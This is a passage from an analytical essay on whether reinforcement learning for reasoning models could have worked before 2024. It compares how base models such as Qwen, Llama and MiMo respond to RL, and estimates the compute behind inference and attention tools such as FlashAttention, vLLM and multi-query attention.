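The results for Mistral Small 24B are more encouraging. Before RL, almost none of its responses to olympiad problems included checking or backtracking, but afterward about half did. A base model therefore doesn't need to check or backtrack often before RL, provided it is good enough at mathematics for the rare examples to earn rewards.

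Generating more rollouts can make up for some weakness in a base model. With one or four rollouts per problem, Mistral Small's training was unstable and could collapse. After 100 steps, the average score was about 6 points higher with 32 rollouts per problem than with 8. A faster engine makes the extra rollouts practical, so faster infrastructure can partly substitute for a stronger base model.

The wrong training recipe can also make a good base model look weak. Before R1, laboratories usually fine-tuned a model on example responses before starting RL. When the team did this to Mistral Small for 2,000 steps on a general dataset, its average score after RL was 33.5%, compared with 49.6% when RL started directly from the base model. The base model scored 27.6% before either kind of training, so fine-tuning first removed almost three-quarters of the gain from RL.

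### Two models released in the same month

Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 both came out in September 2024. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter version of each on the number game Countdown, with identical PPO settings and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

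Qwen's score began to climb around step 30, when its responses became much longer. Before training, it already checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama, and RL made these habits more common in Qwen. Llama rarely did either. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed more of the useful habits overall but still seldom backtracked, so size alone did not produce all of them.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach the small Llama the missing habits. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 Countdown solutions in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately used strategies such as backtracking. After the same RL, Llama matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers, so it had learned the pattern of reasoning. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%.

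Llama also matched Qwen after continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that a larger Qwen model had rewritten to bring out these behaviours. A control text without the behaviours helped little.

A small amount of the right text enabled Llama to improve at Countdown, which faster software alone had not done. Nobody had Claude in 2020, but a laboratory could have cheaply paid people to write 1,000 solutions that include mistakes and corrections, had it known they would help. The result may not extend to GPT-3, however, because Countdown needs only arithmetic and Llama 3.2 had far more pretraining.

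### Mathematics in pretraining

Good habits alone are not enough for harder mathematics. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a cap of 4,096 tokens. Qwen improved across the board, and its correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama learned to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the cap. It gained little and got worse at school word problems.

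Part of this failure may come from the choice of problems. Wang and colleagues used the hard problem set that *SimpleRL-Zoo* gave most of its Qwen models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* gave Llama 3.1 8B easier problems, and the model improved.

Wang and colleagues then gave Llama more pretraining before RL, a stage they call mid-training. Llama improved substantially under RL after mid-training on 20 billion tokens of web mathematics that a language model had cleaned up. After the same amount of data from another mathematics collection, it gained little and its output became repetitive again. In the full version of mid-training, they trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens of a high-quality mixture and then on 20 billion tokens with worked solutions. After RL, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

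Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 220 billion tokens takes roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, a little over 1% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. For a model of GPT-3's size, the same training would take nearly three-quarters as much compute as the original pretraining. A laboratory in 2020 could have had enough compute to apply this remedy to a small model, but it would have had to find or produce the text.

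Xiaomi designed its 7-billion-parameter model MiMo for mathematics and code from the start. According to *MiMo* (2025), the two subjects made up about 70% of the training data in the second of three pretraining stages. Before any RL, the model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0% for Gemma 2 9B.

By the earlier estimate, 16 rollouts per problem would give a mix of right and wrong answers on nearly every problem for MiMo but on only about 5% for Llama. A faster engine could in principle supply the extra rollouts Llama needs, but it would not stop many of the rewards from going to lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time.

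MiMo is strong evidence that pretraining matters, but it is a poor guide to what was possible before o1 because Xiaomi included solutions written by existing reasoning models in the last stage of pretraining. The base model had therefore already seen long chains of thought before reinforcement learning began.

Qwen may also have learned much of its reasoning before RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* attributes Qwen's early habits of checking and reflection to synthetic text in its pretraining data. In the 2025 interview, Lambert told Taylor about a paper he had worked on in which Qwen's scores rose even when RL gave it random rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so in those runs RL must have brought out abilities the model already had.

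### Models from 2022 and earlier

The models in these comparisons date from 2023 or later. There is less evidence from older models, such as GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

Galactica shows how much ability a 2022 model could have. Taylor told Lambert that it solved about 48% of GSM8K problems in one attempt without examples, and that at least one of 100 attempts was right on 98% of the problems. The second figure depends on repeated sampling, and some of the right answers may have come from faulty reasoning. Still, a model that is right about half the time gives RL plenty of correct and incorrect attempts to learn from. The team made several passes through a modest, selected corpus of 105 billion tokens, and the context window was 2,048 tokens, like GPT-3's.

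In 2022, STaR trained an older model on its own correct answers, which Taylor regards as a form of RL. The model was GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and it improved but still solved only about one in ten GSM8K problems. According to Gandhi and colleagues, models trained with such early methods stopped improving after a few rounds and did not learn to use longer thinking well.

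A stronger test would apply R1's method to a large model of that period. Meta's OPT models are suitable because they include a 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3's design and already run on vLLM. A team could extend the context window, start with easy problems and train for thousands of steps. If the model learned to backtrack on school mathematics problems, that would be strong evidence that GPT-3 was a good enough base model for this kind of training.

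A weak model's failure after a few hundred RL steps doesn't prove that it could never learn. Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 and hardly used the word "wait" during its first 4,000. Taylor argues that most open research since R1 has used too little compute, both in the base model and in the number of RL steps, to show what would work at scale.

### Was there a threshold around 2024?

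In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert says reasoning RL became viable with models from about 2024 onwards, citing unnamed "multiple sources". The experiments support the idea that results depend on the base model, but a 2024 release date is only a rough guide to which models will work. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 came out within days of each other and responded very differently to RL. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, also from 2024, solved almost none of the AIME problems.

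The amount and quality of mathematics in a base model's pretraining data predict how well RL will work better than the model's release date does. Laboratories could improve that data at any time, and Wang and colleagues gave Llama more mathematical training after its original pretraining. The amount and quality needed also depend on the task. Mistral 7B was good enough for RL on school mathematics in 2023 but not on competition problems.

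### What better base models owed to the tools

A defender of the precondition view can reply that better infrastructure produced the good base models. If laboratories needed long context windows or FlashAttention to pretrain them, the base-model view is partly an argument for the importance of infrastructure.

Context length explains little of the difference. Llama 3.2 3B accepts 128,000 tokens and Qwen2.5 3B accepts 32,768, yet Qwen learned better. Xiaomi trained MiMo on sequences of 8,192 tokens until the last stage, then on sequences of 32,768 for about 2 trillion tokens, roughly 8% of the total.

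FlashAttention made this pretraining cheaper. Dao's operation count and the speeds he measured on A100s give a rough estimate for a model of MiMo's shape and its 25 trillion tokens of pretraining:

| Attention code and sequence length | A100-hours |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2, 8,192 tokens | 1.8 million |
| Without FlashAttention, 8,192 tokens | 5 million |
| Without FlashAttention, 2,048 tokens | 2.2 million |

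A laboratory without FlashAttention could have trained mostly on short sequences and lengthened the window at the end, as DeepSeek did with V3. This would have taken about a fifth more compute, not counting the extension. The number of tokens mattered more than FlashAttention, since even the lowest compute figure in the table is two to three times that of GPT-3's pretraining.

OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. It finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022, three months after the FlashAttention paper appeared, so the published code can't have contributed much to that run. However, OpenAI may have had its own fast attention code.

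Fast inference has a better claim, because laboratories now use language models to write or clean their pretraining text. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite web pages into a mathematics corpus of 73.8 billion tokens, about three and a half times the estimated 21 billion tokens in R1-Zero's rollouts. Generating that much text at the speeds estimated for GPT-3 on a 2020 stack, within its 2,048-token window, would have taken roughly 0.7 to 2.6 million A100-hours, or about one to four times as many as GPT-3's pretraining.

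Xiaomi likewise used reasoning models to produce part of MiMo's training data. Galactica, however, reached its GSM8K results with a much smaller corpus that its team selected mostly from existing scientific text. Producing synthetic data also requires a capable model. GPT-3 was poor at mathematics, so faster software alone would mostly have let it produce more bad solutions.

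## Whether the tools could have come sooner

A laboratory in 2020 did not have FlashAttention or vLLM, but it might have been able to write them. Some tools can't be developed until there is a new chip or enough compute to test the idea, while others arrive late only because nobody has needed them. A delay of the second kind is weak evidence that reasoning models had to wait for the tool, since a laboratory trying to train such a model would have had a reason to build it.

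### The compute behind each tool

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much compute such inventions take. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the hardware.

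The table lists the entries relevant to long texts and KV caches. The last column converts Barnett's hardware figures into A100s running at peak speed.

| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Share of GPT-3's pretraining | Hardware, in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked attention (Rabe and Staats), 2021 | 1.95 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0006% | Less than 1 |
| Rotary position embeddings, 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 3 |
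| FlashAttention, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 8 |
| Grouped-query attention, 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.6% | 7 |
| Rotary embeddings adjusted for long windows, 2023 | 1.0 × 10²² | 3% | No estimate |
| Latent attention, 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 50% | No estimate |

The FlashAttention experiments would take about 1,200 GPU-hours at the speed Dao measured on A100s without FlashAttention, or roughly $2,500 at $2 per hour. Inventing FlashAttention probably took even less compute. It computes the same result as ordinary attention, so there is no need to train a model to check whether quality suffers, and a few forward and backward passes are enough to measure the speed. Barnett found that 9 of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations for this reason, though some of them needed a large cluster for a short time because they split training across many chips.

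These figures cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the inventors built on, and later tests at larger scale. But Barnett also points out that researchers with less compute could have used less, so the figures are not minimums. This second point matters most for latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced along with a new large model.

New chips don't explain the timing of FlashAttention either. It ran on the A100, which came out in 2020, and programmers had for decades been splitting matrix calculations into blocks that fit in fast memory. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers who wanted more efficient attention mostly tried to reduce the arithmetic by approximating attention, as in Reformer. Dao and colleagues worked on reducing memory traffic instead.

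### Gains that show up in small models

A small experiment is useful only if the gain appears at that scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines an innovation as compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale. It classifies FlashAttention and rotary embeddings as compute-independent.

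They tested several innovations on two small GPT-2-style models, training each for 50,000 steps. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the baseline needs to reach a given error divided by the compute the changed model needs. A value of 2 means the change halves the training compute, and a value below 1 means it makes learning less efficient.

| Change to the baseline | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
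|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

FlashAttention contributes almost nothing to the combined gain of about 3.5. Without it, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings would give 3.4 if their gains multiplied. GPT-3 already had layer normalization, so the combined figure overstates what was missing in 2020.

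FlashAttention reduces running time, which this measure doesn't include. It cut training from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model (about 1.3 times as fast) and from 484 to 320 for the larger one (about 1.5 times as fast). A researcher with modest hardware could therefore have seen the benefit within a day.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that newer position encodings and similar changes help by roughly the same factor at every model size they tested, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They warn against multiplying separate gains. Their full set of changes, starting from an LSTM, an older type of network, made training 7.9 times more efficient, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

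The classification of multi-query attention is more contentious. Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent because its main benefit, faster inference, matters more as models grow. They also cite their training experiments, in which the method made the smaller model learn less efficiently but left the larger one almost unaffected. One critic objected that these experiments measured only training, while multi-query attention is meant to speed up generation. For the inference benefit, Sanderson and colleagues rely on the twelvefold decoding speedup Shazeer reported in 2019, which they did not test themselves.

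Shazeer measured his twelvefold speedup on a small model. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by a member of the team, nevertheless repeats the claim that the benefits were not immediately apparent in 2019 because researchers tested the method mainly on small models. The critic adds that anyone could have predicted the gain for larger models from first principles, and suggests that people may not have cared much about the speed of generation. Lack of interest in speed is the better explanation, since Shazeer had published both the measurement and the formula.

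### Batching and paging

Paged attention and continuous batching also required little compute. *Mapping PagedAttention to Virtual Memory* (2026), a technical blog post, describes vLLM as applying memory-management ideas that operating systems have used for decades. Continuous batching resembles another old operating-system idea, giving a processor the next waiting job as soon as the current one finishes. Cellular batching had applied this idea to neural networks by 2018.

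Neither tool changes what the model computes, so testing them doesn't require a training run. The largest model in the vLLM tests ran on one eight-GPU server. Barnett's catalogue covers only pretraining, not serving software, but by the same accounting both tools would probably count among the innovations that used negligible compute.

University researchers developed FlashAttention, Orca and vLLM, which suggests that such tools did not require a leading laboratory's resources. But before 2022, universities lacked a large model to serve. Meta released OPT, its open copy of GPT-3's design, in May of that year. Kwon's slides, *PagedAttention & vLLM for Efficient LLM Inference*, start with a demonstration that served the 175-billion-parameter OPT that autumn. According to the next slide, an A100 could handle less than one request per second with a 13-billion-parameter model.

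According to the *vLLM* launch post by Kwon, Li and colleagues, the engine had already been running for two months behind Chatbot Arena and the Vicuna demo, two public sites where people talk to language models. The Berkeley team therefore had both a model and users when it built the engine. OpenAI had both from June 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3.

The popularity of chatbots can't be the whole explanation, though, because FlashAttention and Orca came out before ChatGPT. Chatbots also create demand for many short answers. A laboratory needs software for very long answers only if it believes they are worth generating.

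Small experiments might not have convinced anyone that RL on long chains of thought was worth pursuing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this kind of RL probably works very poorly below a certain scale, because a model must succeed sometimes before RL can reinforce its successes. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If this is right, the tools could have been invented with few resources, but the result that would have motivated someone to build them for long rollouts required a larger scale. TinyZero, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to check its work on a number game, is only a partial counterexample because its base model came from 2024.

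### DeepMind's sampling for AlphaCode

Leading laboratories may also have had good tools before the public did. The clearest case is DeepMind's AlphaCode, which solves programming-contest problems by writing many programs and keeping those that pass example tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the system sampled up to a million programs per problem, which made sampling speed a priority.

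DeepMind used multi-query attention to sample from AlphaCode faster. In a test with models of about 1 billion parameters, it raised the rate nearly thirteenfold, from 0.37 to 4.74 samples per second on each TPU. The system solved about the same share of problems with it (17.3%) as without it (17.0%). The largest AlphaCode model, with 41 billion parameters, had 48 query heads and 16 key-value heads, an arrangement that Ainslie and colleagues published as grouped-query attention over a year later. DeepMind chose this arrangement partly to suit how it split the model across chips.

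DeepMind drew a million samples from each of five models for each of its 117 validation problems, so the 41-billion-parameter model alone generated 117 million programs of up to 768 tokens. If these programs averaged 200 tokens, they totaled 23 billion, slightly more than the estimate for all of R1-Zero's rollouts.

So by early 2022, before the public had FlashAttention, Orca or vLLM, DeepMind could generate text on the scale of R1-Zero's training and check it automatically. It used the samples to choose which programs to submit, and it trained the model with RL on a fixed dataset of people's past contest submissions. AlphaCode's samples were short programs without a chain of thought, so they are evidence of how many tokens a laboratory could generate but not of how long each rollout could be.

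### Google's serving of PaLM

Google's work on its language model PaLM provides evidence about length. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes serving versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters on TPU v4 chips. The table converts the paper's timings into tokens per second. In each test, the model wrote 64 tokens at the end of a context of about 2,048.

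| Model and aim | Chips | Sequences at once | Tokens per second, each sequence | Tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 billion, fast replies | 64 | 64 | 35 | 35 |
| 540 billion, high throughput | 64 | 512 | 11 | 85 |
| 62 billion, fast replies | 16 | 32 | 88 | 175 |
| 62 billion, high throughput | 8 | 512 | 13 | 803 |

The PaLM model in the first two rows has three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and a TPU v4 has less memory bandwidth than the first A100. Yet at high throughput PaLM generated 85 tokens per second per chip, close to the theoretical limit of 94 for GPT-3 on A100s with a similar context. Its multi-query attention gave the chips much less cache to read.

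Using multi-query attention across many chips took some care. The usual layout gives each chip some of the attention heads, but here all the heads share one set of keys and values, so every chip would need a copy of the cache. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the complete caches of some of the sequences. The chips then have to exchange data at every step, but only for the newest token of each sequence, which is far less data than the cache holds.

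With this layout, 64 chips could hold the caches of 128 sequences of up to 43,000 tokens each, compared with 1,320 tokens each for ordinary attention. The 43,000-token limit is above the 32,768-token cap DeepSeek used for most of R1-Zero's training. In tests on a version of the model cut to eight layers, attention took at most 31% of the running time at lengths of up to 32,768 tokens.

At 85 tokens per second per chip, generating R1-Zero's estimated 21 billion tokens would take about 68,000 chip-hours. With static batching and rollouts of uneven length, the total might be two to four times higher. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, so by November 2022 Google could have generated a comparable number of tokens from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, with a manageable amount of compute. A rollout of 8,192 tokens would have taken nearly 13 minutes at 11 tokens per second. PaLM was trained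 on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so Google would also have had to extend its context window.

These measurements also support the estimate that a GPT-3 redesigned with multi-query attention would have been affordable to sample from in 2020. That estimate assumed that generation would use a third of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. Pope and colleagues measured 33% for the larger model and 37% for the smaller one, but with software from 2022.

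### What is known about OpenAI's engine

OpenAI has revealed much less. When it opened its API in June 2020, it said it was running GPT-3 models "with many speed and throughput improvements", but didn't describe them in the announcement. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, it credited "system-wide optimizations" with cutting ChatGPT's cost by 90% since December. vLLM was publicly released about three months later. Better batching and cache management could explain much of the saving, but so could a smaller model or lower-precision arithmetic.

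The most detailed account comes from Evan Morikawa, who led ChatGPT's engineering team. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Scaling ChatGPT*, he explains that GPU memory was the most frequent bottleneck. The system kept many users' KV caches there, discarded those of idle conversations, and had to recompute them if the user came back.

Morikawa's team at OpenAI initially tracked how busy the GPUs were, but this was misleading because a GPU can count as busy while mostly waiting for memory. They eventually settled on batch size and KV-cache use as their main measures. This suggests that OpenAI was still learning to manage the cache at scale after ChatGPT's launch, though Morikawa doesn't give dates for the individual techniques or describe how the engine scheduled its batches.

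OpenAI had its own serving software from 2020 and made large efficiency gains before vLLM was public. It is unknown whether OpenAI had anything like paged attention or continuous batching in 2020 or 2021. It also hasn't disclosed what software generated o1's rollouts, but it is reasonable to infer that it didn't depend on the public tools, since it had been running its own engine for four years by then.

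### What open tools did for small groups

Open tools could have made the first reasoning models possible or let many more people train them. The case for wider access is stronger. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes vLLM as widely used to serve models and notes that the major training and inference frameworks now include FlashAttention.

DeepSeek falls between the two cases. It generated R1's rollouts with vLLM, but its engineers had also written their own efficient serving system, so they could probably have managed without vLLM.

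A university group could not have written an engine so easily. Aghajohari and colleagues compared Delethink with an ordinary RL run that took about 69 hours on eight H100s, or about $1,100 of GPU time at $2 per GPU-hour. The table applies slowdowns from the earlier estimates to this run, assuming that rollouts take 90% of each step.

| Software for generating rollouts | Time for the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
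| Current engine | 3 days | $1,100 |
| Static batching, carefully written | 9 days | $3,300 |
| Static batching, carelessly written | 22 days | $8,300 |
| 24 times slower than the current engine | 62 days | $24,000 |

The last row uses the highest relative throughput that Kwon and colleagues reported in their launch post, up to 24 times that of Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for running models. That figure comes from a serving test, and the difference is probably smaller for RL. But even the middle rows would have been a serious burden for a group with one server. A study like *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which compared ten base models, requires many such runs.

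A large laboratory could easily pay a $24,000 bill. The same slowdown can therefore multiply costs for OpenAI but make the training nearly impossible for a small university group.

Efficient generation was not enough by itself. vLLM had been public for about 19 months when DeepSeek released R1, and the methods university groups published in that time, such as VinePPO, brought modest gains. TinyZero appeared within days of R1. It was built with Qwen's openly available base models and veRL, an existing RL framework that could use vLLM to generate rollouts. Both had been available for months, so what was new in January 2025 was DeepSeek's demonstration that a simple recipe worked.
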